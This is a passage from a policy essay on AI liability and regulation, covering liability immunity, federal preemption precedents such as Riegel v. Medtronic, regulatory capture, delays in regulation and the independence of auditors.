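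Obeying a safety rule usually helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee that it wins, because a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more than the legal minimum. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a stronger protection, immunity from liability, as a "carrot" that lawmakers could offer in return for audits and openness. Full immunity would have the same weakness as Geistfeld's benchmark for self-driving cars, because a company that met the standard would gain little in court by exceeding it. A weaker defence, which victims could defeat by proving that the company knew the standard was inadequate, would keep some of the incentive to exceed it.

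In November, officials from the president's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Such a policy could take very different forms. Under a long-standing aviation programme, pilots who report their own accidental violations can avoid a penalty, but passengers can still sue an airline after a crash. A rule that kept a developer's incident report out of court might be worth accepting in order to learn about the incident, as long as victims could still sue over the harm using other evidence.

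Federal law can block a lawsuit altogether by preempting state law. Charles Riegel was injured when a catheter burst during heart surgery. In 2008 the Supreme Court rejected his family's claims against Medtronic because the federal regulator had approved the device and a clause in the medical device statute barred states from adding safety requirements, which the Court read to include tort duties. A year later the Court allowed Diana Levine, a musician who lost her arm after an injection, to keep about $6.7 million from a drug company. The same regulator had approved the drug's label, but the statute on drugs had no such clause.

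Similarly, if Congress required approval for AI models, one sentence in the statute could decide whether victims could still sue the developer of an approved model. Transformer reports that none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. That is reassuring, but a bill should mention tort claims expressly. Even this may not be enough to preserve them. In 2000, the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag, although the federal statute said that compliance did not excuse a company from common-law liability. The majority thought the claim conflicted with a regulation that deliberately gave carmakers a choice of safety equipment.

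Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws wholesale. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of these laws in court, but an executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself.

### The case against a regulator

Dickinson's worry that industries shape regulation for their own benefit applies to AI safety rules too. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic has presented lawmakers with its own draft of a safety bill. A company will find it easier to comply with rules based on its own practices, though proposing them isn't evidence of bad faith, and a developer may well understand the dangers better than a congressional committee. Exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 mostly does, reduces the risk that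 regulation will shut out competitors, but it doesn't prevent the largest companies from agreeing on weak rules for themselves.

Regulators also have trouble hiring experts, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. When regulators can't hire enough specialists, they tend to rely on the industry's. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees. The agency's officials did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The victims' families could still sue Boeing, which is a strong argument for keeping liability even when a regulator has approved the product.

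Then there is delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, the agents in use when the measures began could handle tasks

2<sup>18 ÷ 4</sup> ≈ 23

times as long as those in use when the law passed. Rules about particular techniques would probably be out of date by then, though duties to report incidents or admit inspectors would last longer. Courts are no faster. The Supreme Court decided Riegel's case almost twelve years after his operation.

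Outside auditors could supply expertise more quickly, but it matters who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In their 2013 paper, they reported that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories cut their pollution. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire their own auditors.
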